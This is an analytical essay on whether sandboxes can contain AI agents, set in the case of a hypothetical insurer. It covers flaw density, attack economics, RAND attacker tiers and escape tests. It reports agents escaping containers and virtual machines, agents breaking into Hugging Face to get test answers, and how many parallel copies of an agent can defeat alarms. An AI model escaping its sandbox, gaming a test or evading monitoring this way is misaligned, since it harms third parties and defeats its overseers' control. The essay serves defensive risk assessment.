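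Fixing flaws therefore defeats the strict form of the argument only if the fixes reduce the attacker's chance of success fast enough. Whether they do depends partly on how many flaws there are.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

In 2014 Schneier asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. The answer matters because, as a post on the security mailing list Dailydave explains, fixing one flaw is a real improvement in a program that has six but makes no detectable difference in one that has six thousand.

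Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. He relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. It follows that no general method can list all the flaws in every program. He also points out that a flaw is a violation of somebody's security policy, so a change in policy can create a flaw in unchanged code.

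The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that every program has flaws. The seL4 developers proved a good deal about one kernel, and Spring accepts that specialised tools can establish specific properties of specific systems. The theorem also applies to attackers, who have no general method for finding flaws. An unlimited supply of flaws would be little use to them if the remaining ones were nearly impossible to find. The sceptic needs evidence from real software about how often people find flaws.

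Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that flaws in a program become rarer as they are fixed, but could not rule out that people keep finding them at a constant rate for years. If they do, fixing the flaws achieves very little. Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. If flaws didn't become rarer there, they presumably wouldn't in less careful projects.

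The study covered 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. Ozment and Schechter checked old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared, and 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But the decline was slow, with the old flaws reported at a median age of at least 2.6 years, counting from the start of the study.

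Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the study period, leaving around 40. The estimate came from the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. In its usual form, this model has the rate of discovery fall roughly as one over the elapsed time, much like the 0.1/n series. The total number of discoveries therefore has no finite limit, so the 68% is probably best treated as a rough figure. The study also couldn't measure how hard people were looking. If fewer people searched OpenBSD in the later years, reports would have fallen even if the code had been as flawed as before.

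The other 53 flaws arrived in later versions, so the developers were adding new flaws while they removed old ones. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. It found that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

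Ablon and Bogart at RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), gathered between 2002 and 2016 for flaws that were zero-days at the time. They calculated that an exploit remained usable for 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

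When two teams search a program and find few of the same flaws, it may have many. If it has 100 equally visible flaws and each team finds 20, they will have about four in common. If it has 1,000, they will probably have none. But real flaws are not equally visible, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who collect exploits privately may look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who publish them. They conclude that flaws may be dense, very hard to find, or both. The difference matters to the sceptic's argument because only flaws that an attacker can find raise the chance of success per try. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection is small and perhaps atypical, and that it measures how often flaws become public, whereas the worry is usually that another attacker has found them in secret.

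### Firefox in 2026

AI models have since made it much easier to search for software flaws. Mozilla gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to Firefox's source code, and in April 2026 released a version of the browser with fixes for 271 flaws the model had found. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), an attacker could exploit 180 of them just by getting someone to visit a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources that month, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

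The sceptic could fairly point to those 271 flaws as proof that years of expert attention had left plenty behind, since Firefox is one of the most closely studied programs in the world. Mozilla drew the opposite conclusion, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its main evidence is that the model found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This would mean that the flaws belong to a familiar and limited population, and that making them easier to find helps the defender more than the attacker. When each flaw takes months of expert work to find, an attacker has time to look for one but a defender doesn't have time to look for them all.

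Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that automated tools can now cover the full space of such bugs "as far as we can tell". That was probably too hopeful. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that another model had found 81 more. Either the earlier search missed most of these flaws, or developers introduced many of them after April.

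The fall from 271 to 81 is only weak evidence that the supply of flaws is running down, because the two searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of effort. Between February and April, Mozilla's count rose from 22 fixes with Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, to 271 with Mythos Preview. The code can't have become twelve times worse in that time, so at least some of the increase must have come from better searching. An attacker's chance per try can therefore rise even while the defender is fixing flaws.

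OpenBSD offers a similar warning. A personal blog post, ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026), describes using an ordinary AI model to find a bug almost 30 years old in the system's file-transfer program. If the date is right, the bug was there when Ozment and Schechter's study period began. (It is one person's report, and a bug isn't always a security flaw.)

A fix also protects only the people who install it. An attacker can compare the new version with the old one, work out what the flaw was, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that AI models shorten that work, and Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, can do it. For an insurer that installs updates quarterly, the chance of a successful attack may go up on the day the fix comes out.

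Keeping the number of flaws down also takes a lot of work. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Holley warned that many volunteers who maintain free software have neither access to the best models nor time to deal with the flaws those models find. Mozilla also worries that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone finds them.

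Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed an answer that fits most of this evidence. Flaws can become sparse in a program if enough people study it, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. The premise that real software always contains undiscovered flaws is therefore a good working assumption for the insurer's whole system. It is much less certain that an attacker could still find and use a flaw in a small component that rarely changes and that many people have searched. The package server has probably had far less attention than Firefox, so the insurer should probably worry about it more than about the better-known software around it.

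### Whether one try resembles the next

The table of repeated tries assumed that attempts are independent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) has figures that allow a rough check of this assumption. In a prompt injection test run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on roughly 0.1% of single attempts. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures, the success rate was around 5–6%. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% chance of success on each would give about 9.5% after 100 attempts.

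The gap could come entirely from rounding rather than from dependence between attempts. Anthropic gives the first figure only as "roughly 0.1%", and a true rate of 0.05% or 0.06% would round to that. At those rates, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5% or 6% of the time, so the data can't settle whether the attempts are independent.

If the gap is real, the most likely explanation is that some targets are easier than others. Suppose that one attempt in 70 succeeds in 7% of the test's scenarios, and that no attempt ever succeeds in the other 93%. The average success rate is then 0.1% on a single attempt and 5.3% after 100 attempts, about as reported. But after a million attempts it is still only 7%, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives near certainty. The first 100 attempts aren't enough to tell whether this is the case or whether attacks would eventually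 succeed in every scenario. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Geer and Callas similarly note that security deals with "sentient opponents", unlike the random faults for which engineers usually do such calculations.

These figures measure how well a model resists prompt injection, and they don't apply to a barrier around a model that is trying to get out. A model's resistance is statistical, but most software checks are deterministic. If the insurer's proxy correctly refuses a request, it will refuse the identical request every time, except where a flaw depends on precise timing. The "chance per try" against such a barrier mostly reflects the attacker's ignorance about which input would work, if any would. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a failed attempt and needs new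 ideas to make progress. A more skilled model is probably a bigger threat here than a more patient one.

### Tries that set off an alarm

The formula also assumes that an attacker can fail as often as necessary without consequences. Suppose instead that each try has a probability d of alerting someone who ends the attempt. Let S be the chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on the number of tries. Either the first try succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they started, so

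S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p / (p + d − pd).

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 1% chance of being detected (d), and detection ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds about 9% of the time. If d is 10%, success falls to 1%, and if d is 0.1%, it rises to 50%. The attacker's overall chance depends on the ratio of p to d, so a patient attacker gains nothing by making each attempt ten times less noticeable if that also makes it ten times less likely to work.

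Detection reverses the old saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, because the attacker now has to go unnoticed on every attempt. This works only if the alarm covers the attempts that matter and someone acts on it. An outsider can buy or download the software the insurer uses, search that copy for flaws, and attack only after finding one, so the insurer never sees the failed attempts. An agent in a sandbox can sometimes do the same if the package server's code is public and the agent can run its own copy.

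Isolation can also reduce d. Anthropic reports that when it put code execution for Cowork, its assistant for office work, inside a VM, customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity there. The company now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What "determined" means for an AI agent

A determined human attacker has a motive strong enough to outlast boredom, expense and the fear of prison. An AI agent can persist without such a motive, or any hostility, because it runs in a loop and can treat a failed attempt to leave the sandbox much like a failed attempt to compile a program, as a reason to try something else. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write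 down.

However, the insurer partly controls how persistent its own agent can be, because it pays for the computing time and can end every run after six hours. A criminal who hijacks the agent through a claim form gets only the time left in that run, but can file another form the next day. The insurer has no such control over an agent that someone else runs against its network from outside, which is limited only by the attacker's budget.

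Running many copies of a model increases the number of tries more than persistence does. A thousand copies can make 100,000 tries in the time one copy makes 100. If the tries were independent, a one-in-100,000 chance of success per try would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they have the same training and tend to have the same ideas, so some may repeat approaches that have already failed. The attacker can reduce this repetition by giving the copies different instructions or letting them share what they learn. Sharing also lets one copy build on another's partial success.

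Running many copies of an agent can also defeat the alarm. In the example with a 9% chance of ever succeeding, suppose the operator shuts down only the copy that was caught, learns nothing from it and lets a new one start. The chance that at least one copy has escaped is 61% after ten copies and 99% after fifty. If the first alarm shuts down every copy, the chance stays near 9% as long as the copies take turns. But if a thousand copies all make their first try at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through before anyone can react. Limiting how many agents run at once can therefore matter as much as limiting how long each one runs.

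### What "eventually" leaves out

The sceptic is right that the insurer shouldn't assume its sandbox will hold forever. If nobody stops an attacker, and the chance of success on each try stays above some fixed minimum, the attacker will eventually get through. But "eventually" is too vague to guide a decision until someone specifies a time span, a budget and a rule for stopping.

A sandbox that is safe enough for a single project may not be safe enough for a permanent service, because the chance of an escape grows with the number of runs. Suppose that each daily run of the insurer's agent has an independent 0.1% chance of ending in an escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 6% over a three-month project of 60 runs, 22% over a year of 250 runs, and 92% over ten years.

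The budget is the number of attempts, how many happen at once, and the skill of whoever makes them. The stopping rule specifies what ends an attempt and whether that ends every copy or only one. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the tester he quotes recommended something similar, namely limiting how long agents can operate and giving them a fresh environment for each use, which stops them from building on earlier progress.

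The same tester reported that an agent had failed to escape from Firecracker, a micro-VM system, but might have succeeded "given even more time". Nobody can refute that, because any boundary that has held so far might fail later. Testers can check a more specific claim, such as that an agent of a given strength has less than a 5% chance of escaping in 60 runs, if each run lasts six hours and the first alarm stops everything. A large number of failed test attacks puts an upper limit on p, the chance of escape per run, although Anderson thought that a failed attack revealed almost nothing. If n independent runs produce no escape, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. The 5% claim requires p to be below about 0.085%, so testers would need roughly 3,500 runs without an escape, by an agent that was really trying. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the insurer moved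 to a more capable model.

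## What an attack costs and who would pay it

A tested claim of that kind covers one agent working for a fixed number of hours. To judge whether an attacker would put in more effort than the testers did, the insurer needs to know what a successful attack costs and what the attacker would gain from it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out design principles for secure computers, Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a work factor from physical security. To apply it, the designer compares the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. The password may be good enough against a person at a terminal, who would need 53 days to try them all at one guess every ten seconds, but a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than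 half a second.

They warned that the idea fits computers imperfectly. Many protections can't be defeated by working through a list of possibilities. An attacker can only wait for the hardware to fail or search for a mistake in the program, and it is very hard to estimate how long either will take. The cost of getting past the insurer's proxy is therefore the cost of finding a flaw, which nobody knows until someone has found one.

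### How safes are rated

Safe makers have a similar problem, and they deal with it by making claims that people can check. A TL-15 rating means that skilled testers attacked the safe's door with a stated set of tools for 15 minutes and failed to get in. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers do the work, the clock runs only while they are using their tools, and a hole of six square inches counts as getting in. Nobody certifies a safe as impossible to open, and Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes a TL-15 safe as offering "a limited degree of protection".

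Higher ratings require a safe to resist for longer, against more tools, or on more sides. The list in KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* ends with TXTL-60X6, for a safe that resists tools, torches and explosives for an hour on all six sides. Sellers differ slightly on the units. KL Security describes TL-15 as a test of 15 man-minutes, which two testers would use up in seven and a half minutes. At the low end, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a gun safe rating given when one technician with common hand tools fails to get in within five minutes.

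The US government also considers whether anyone would notice a break-in. Federal agencies must keep classified material in containers that have passed federal tests (GSA, 2026). According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. Forced entry leaves obvious damage, covert entry leaves traces an expert inspector would find, and surreptitious entry leaves no trace. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed therefore needs only ten minutes, so the cabinet is useful mainly in a building where guards would arrive sooner than that.

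These ratings go out of date. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, quoted the head of UL's safe-testing program as saying that burglars' tools keep improving, so safes that passed in the past have to be "re-proofed". Reviews took place every seven years.

Packet Storm's *Cyber UL* summarises a proposal to rate computer security in the same way, because existing ratings had little to do with reality. For the insurer, an honest rating might be that an agent running a named model, with the package server's source code and $10,000 of computing time, failed to escape this exact configuration in September 2026. That would be far more useful than "secure", but less useful than the rating on a safe. A burglar who has opened one safe has to do most of the work again on the next, whereas somebody who finds a flaw in a popular sandbox can use it against every customer who hasn't installed the fix. New AI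 models also arrive every few months, so a seven-year interval would be far too long.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who is in it for the money should go ahead when

p × V > C,

where V is what the prize is worth to the attacker, p is the chance of success, and C is the cost of the attempt, including whatever the attacker expects to lose by getting caught. The smallest prize worth attacking for is therefore C/p.

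V can be very different from what the owner would lose. A leak of medical histories might cost the insurer millions in lawsuits even if a thief could sell them for very little. Blackmail brings the two amounts closer, since the insurer might pay a lot to prevent publication.

Suppose an attempt to break out of a certain kind of sandbox costs $500,000 and works half the time, and better tools then cut the cost to $5,000. These numbers are invented.

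| What the sandbox holds | Value to the attacker | Expected gain | Worth $500,000? | Worth $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased drug design | $10 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years of claim files | $400,000 | $200,000 | No | Yes |
| A supplier's price list | $40,000 | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| Fifty claims without names | $500 | $250 | No | No |

The smallest payoff that justifies an attack has dropped from $1 million to $10,000. The claim files were safe because they were not worth attacking. The lower threshold makes them a worthwhile target, even though the insurer has changed nothing.

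The lower price also widens the range of possible attackers. At the old price, an attacker had to find half a million dollars and accept an even chance of losing it, which a state or a large gang could do but a lone criminal could not. At the new price, a great many people can afford an attempt, and those who fail can save up and try again.

The insurer might respond by dividing the claims among a hundred sandboxes, so that each holds only $4,000 worth. This works if each escape takes separate effort. But much of the cost of an attack is usually the cost of finding the flaw, which the attacker pays once. Call that F, and let m be the cost of using the flaw on each target. Attacking n similar targets pays when

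n × (pV − m) > F.

If m is $100 and p is still one half, each sandbox brings in $1,900 on average. If finding the flaw costs $5,000, the attack is worthwhile with three sandboxes. If it costs $500,000, the attacker needs 264, which is more than the insurer has. But the attacker can also rob other companies that run the same software.

### Why most attacks never happen

The sceptic assumed a determined attacker who keeps trying. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argue, in effect, that most possible attackers never start. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), they ask why most internet users seem to escape harm each year if a system is only as strong as its weakest link and nearly everyone has a weak link somewhere.

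Their explanation is that someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average, so it isn't enough for the attack to pay off against some of them. In their example, an attacker who knows the name of a person's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding each name takes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, and that one person in 10,000 uses the name as a bank password and has $2,000 to steal. Finding a million names costs $1 million and opens 100 accounts, which yield $200,000, so the attacker loses $800,000. Those 100 people have passwords that are easy to find, but they are protected because the attacker can't tell them apart from the other 999,900 without paying for the search.

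For ordinary users, I expect this is the best reply to the sceptic. It also explains why the fact that an attack is possible is such a poor predictor of whether anybody will carry it out.

The argument is weaker for the insurer. It covers attackers who can't tell in advance which targets will pay, and an insurance company with ten years of medical claims is an obvious target. An attacker who has already chosen the company needs to find only the weakest point in its defenses.

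The argument also depends on prices. If software can find each dog's name for a cent, the search costs $10,000 and the same attack makes a profit of $190,000.

### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb looked at the problem from the owner's side. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), model a company that must decide how much to spend on protecting one set of information. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. If it spends z, that chance falls to S(z, v), and the company gains

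[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. The model assumes that each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before. It also assumes that the company makes a single decision, cares only about the average outcome, and faces attackers who don't react to what it does.

Suppose that an attack on the insurer is certain, a breach would cost $5 million, and v is 20%, so the expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that the first $50,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, the next $50,000 brings it down to a third of its original level, and so on, which gives

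S = v / (1 + z/50,000).

The best amount to spend is then about $174,000. This cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 4.5% and leaves the insurer about $603,000 better off on average. Spending more would make the files safer still, but the extra cost would exceed the expected savings.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of S, the right amount to spend is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. This is a ceiling, though people sometimes treat it as a recommended budget. In the example, the right amount is only 17%.

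*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the rule to many other forms of S, while Willemson and Hausken have found cases where it fails. Isolation could be such a case. If a separate machine for the agent costs $600,000 and removes the whole risk, and nothing cheaper helps, the insurer should spend 60% of its $1 million expected loss. Partial isolation may be worth nothing, which would break the assumption that the first dollars spent do the most good.

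A company that counts only its own losses will also spend too little from society's point of view, because the people whose medical histories leak suffer too. The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows S for a real sandbox, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. The model is most useful for showing which guesses the decision depends on. For example, if attacks become cheaper, both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds probably go up, and a budget that was right last year is then too small.

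### RAND's five kinds of attacker

When the secret is a frontier AI model, the attacker may be a government that doesn't need to make a profit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore sorts attackers by what they can bring to an operation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and defined five "operational capacity" categories. Each has a matching security level that is likely to stop attackers in that category.

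| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with general computer skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One security professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
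| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

In the invented example, the price of an escape fell from $500,000 to $5,000, so a single professional could afford what had previously required a crime syndicate's budget.

Model weights are valuable enough to attract the top categories of attackers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model costs very little. If a thief valued GPT-4's weights at their training cost, a $10 million operation would be profitable on average with any chance of success above 13%. A state might value the weights at much more.

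RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from password guessing to armed break-ins and ways into air-gapped networks. The experts judged only eight to be feasible for states but not for the first three categories of attacker. They agreed much less about the most capable attackers than about the weaker ones, so the upper half of the scale is more of an informed guess.

RAND also explains why a price list can mislead. An analyst might estimate that buying or developing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a state that already maintains such tools pays only the extra cost of using one again. In the earlier formula, the state has already spent F on something else, so the insurer's calculation should use only m.

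RAND's isolation requirements get stricter at higher security levels. At SL3, RAND wants software to use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. For SL5, it recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights. Limiting the transfer speed slows theft because the weights are so large. Commercial models can't be sealed off completely, however, because customers expect to use them online.

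Such limits don't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the same five-level scheme to research ideas, points out that someone can reveal an important technique in a short conversation.

No one has published a complete assessment of which level each laboratory has reached. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its models, including limits on the rate of outgoing data. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That corresponds roughly to SL3 in RAND's scheme. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns RAND's top level into 43 detailed controls, aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. This schedule implies that the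 laboratories have not yet reached SL5.

### What AI does to the price

RAND's experts estimated what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some of these estimates might change substantially. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, predicts that AI models will give more power to attackers with fewer resources. If so, a budget of $10,000 will buy more than RAND estimated for its second category of attacker.

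Ablon and Bogart found that, before these models existed, experts who had already found a flaw took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit for it. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but 7% without the descriptions. With the descriptions, each success cost about $8.80. The researchers put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work. The estimated saving was therefore less than threefold, for flaws that other people had already found, and it depends on a guess about how long the expert would take.

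Finding new flaws has since become cheap too. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also repaired many of the flaws, so lower costs help defenders as well.

Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview reports the cost of searching a much harder target, OpenBSD, for flaws. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic cautioned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The work factor is therefore the cost of the whole search. Even so, $20,000 is a small sum for searching one of the most carefully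 written operating systems.

The evidence all suggests that attacks are getting cheaper, so the insurer would be unwise to rely on an estimate of attack costs from before 2025. But it doesn't establish that escapes have become a hundred times cheaper. The figures come from different tasks, and most cover the cost of finding a flaw in source code that the searcher can study without time pressure. An attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack, reach the target and avoid setting off the alarm.

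### Agents that do not pay for their attacks

The attacker's rule assumes that an attacker compares the value of the data with the cost of the attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find information about a test they were taking. Benchmark answers have almost no market value, so anyone relying on the data's value to predict attacks would not have predicted this one.

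The rule was wrong about both the prize and the cost. Training had shaped the agents to complete tasks, so the prize was progress on the task, regardless of what the data would sell for. The cost was computing time that OpenAI had already agreed to pay for, and the agents did not face the prospect of prison, which deters many human attackers. For an agent like this, a better rule is that an attack becomes likely when escaping would take less computing time than the run has left and the model rates that route as more promising than the permitted ones.

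This makes Florêncio and Herley's argument less reassuring. They argue that attackers stay away when an attack would lose money, but a company that runs thousands of agents has already paid for thousands of possible attempts. Removing names from the claims still makes the insurer's files less attractive to a thief and limits the harm if they leak, but it doesn't stop an agent that breaks out while looking for a missing package.

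The work factor still applies, as long as the insurer measures it in computing time. Suppose that finding a way out takes $20,000 of computing on average, that progress in one run doesn't carry over to the next, and that the chance of success is the same for every dollar spent. A $200 run spent entirely on trying to escape has about a 1% chance of succeeding. Over 60 such runs, the chance is 45%. If the agent uses only a tenth of its time trying to escape, the chance over 60 runs drops to about 6%. But if better models cut the average cost to $200, a single run devoted to escaping has a 63% chance. The insurer can lower these chances by cutting the budget for each run.

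Gordon and Loeb's calculation also still works for deciding what to spend, but the insurer has to estimate the inputs differently. It has to estimate the chance of an attack by testing how often its own agent tries to get out, rather than by asking who would want the claims. It also has to count the harm to outsiders, since the victim in 2026 was a different company from the one running the agents.

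A criminal who hijacks the insurer's agent still fits the original rule, because they want something worth money. But the criminal pays only for the claim form with the hidden instructions, and the insurer pays for the computing time the attack uses.

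## How sandboxes and virtual machines hold against AI agents in tests

To choose a computing budget for each run, the insurer needs to know roughly how long an escape takes. Few people have tried to measure this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, counts only six papers on escape tests and related benchmarks, and one of the six instead tests whether models will run code already known to be risky. The most useful evidence comes from a benchmark for containers and an informal test of a virtual machine.

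### Containers with a planted weakness

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test whether an AI agent can break out of a container. Researchers from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released it in March 2026. In each task, the agent controls a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights there, and tries to read a file on the host. The agent knows it has to get out but not how. The researchers planted a known weakness in every task, so escape is always possible.

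Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that starts and manages large numbers of containers. Eight concern the runtime, which sets up each container and controls what it can access, and six concern the kernel. The easiest weaknesses to exploit are configuration mistakes, such as a container that can write to the host's settings. The hardest are published flaws in old software that the researchers estimate would take an expert an hour or two to exploit.

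The host in these tests is a virtual machine with no known flaws. An agent that escapes the container is still confined to that virtual machine and can't reach the researchers' systems.

Nine models attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The two best, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each escaped in about half their attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%.

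| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, all the escapes reported in March used known misconfigurations or published flaws, and the tests found no new ones. The benchmark measures whether an agent can find and use an existing weakness, not how often real containers have one. Owners can avoid the kinds of weakness it contains by configuring containers carefully and installing updates promptly. But the easy tasks copy mistakes that developers make, especially in quick experiments.

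Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost around $1, which comes to about $2.50 per escape on medium-difficulty tasks, where the success rate was 40%. Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the two best models what the weakness was. On hard tasks, this roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate but made little difference to GPT-5 once the budget was above 100,000 tokens. Finding the flaw must therefore have been a large part of what made the hard tasks difficult for Claude Opus 4.5.

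Newer models soon improved on the zero in the bottom row of the table. The researchers gave them up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once and failed in only 14 of its 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds of theirs. The newer models had forty times the token budget of the earlier ones, so their greater ability may explain only part of the improvement.

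In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would stop the agent and probably alert the owner. On these tasks, though, crashes would have alerted the owner to only about one attempt in six.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers also found agents escaping by routes other than the planted weakness, which they had assumed was the only way to the file. In two cases, the container had a network connection to the outer virtual machine, which still accepted its maker's default login. In two others, agents used a different flaw in the same old kernel. The default login is the more worrying case for the insurer because its sandbox has a network connection to the package server.

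Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on ordinary containers alone. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### An ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used its early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to test a virtual machine (VM). The tester asked the model to break out of the sort of VM he would normally use as a sandbox and read a file on the host. His account, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, is the one Schneier quoted.

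The VM ran on a host computer using Debian 12, a version of Linux that changes slowly and was no longer the latest stable release. The VM depended on two main pieces of software. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, lets the VM's code run directly on the processor. QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, imitates the rest of a computer, such as its disks and network card.

The test had three rounds:

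- In the first, the host froze after about an hour. The agent had written its own attack on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier, and for which no public attack existed.
- The tester then installed every update that Debian 12 offered. The agent escaped through two flaws in the library that gives the VM its network connection. One was public, but Debian still supplied the vulnerable version. The library's developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug without labelling it a security problem.
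- Finally, the tester rebuilt QEMU and the network library from the newest source code, with only the features he needed. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped by combining four flaws. Three were unknown when it found them. The fourth already had a fix in the newest Linux kernel, but not in Debian's.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attack crashed the host and never delivered the file, which is a failure by Marchand and colleagues' scoring. The tester was confident that the agent would have made the attack work with more revision, and he may be right. The later rounds are more important because they show that an up-to-date VM of this kind can fail to contain an agent.

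The agent also attacked Firecracker, the micro-VM software that Amazon's cloud uses. It again crashed the host by exploiting kernel flaws already fixed in the newest version of Linux, but it did not escape the virtual machine. A crash would interrupt the insurer's work but would not expose the claim files.

The test involved one tester, one computer and, as far as the account shows, one run in each setup. The tester told the agent to escape and let it download code and research papers. He also restarted the machine whenever the agent froze it, whereas a company might well end the run if its server froze. The agent started outside the VM and logged in to it, because the tester expected crashes. He accepted that this made cheating possible and relied on checking the final attack afterwards. The host's protections against known processor flaws were off, although the agent could not exploit those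 flaws reliably.

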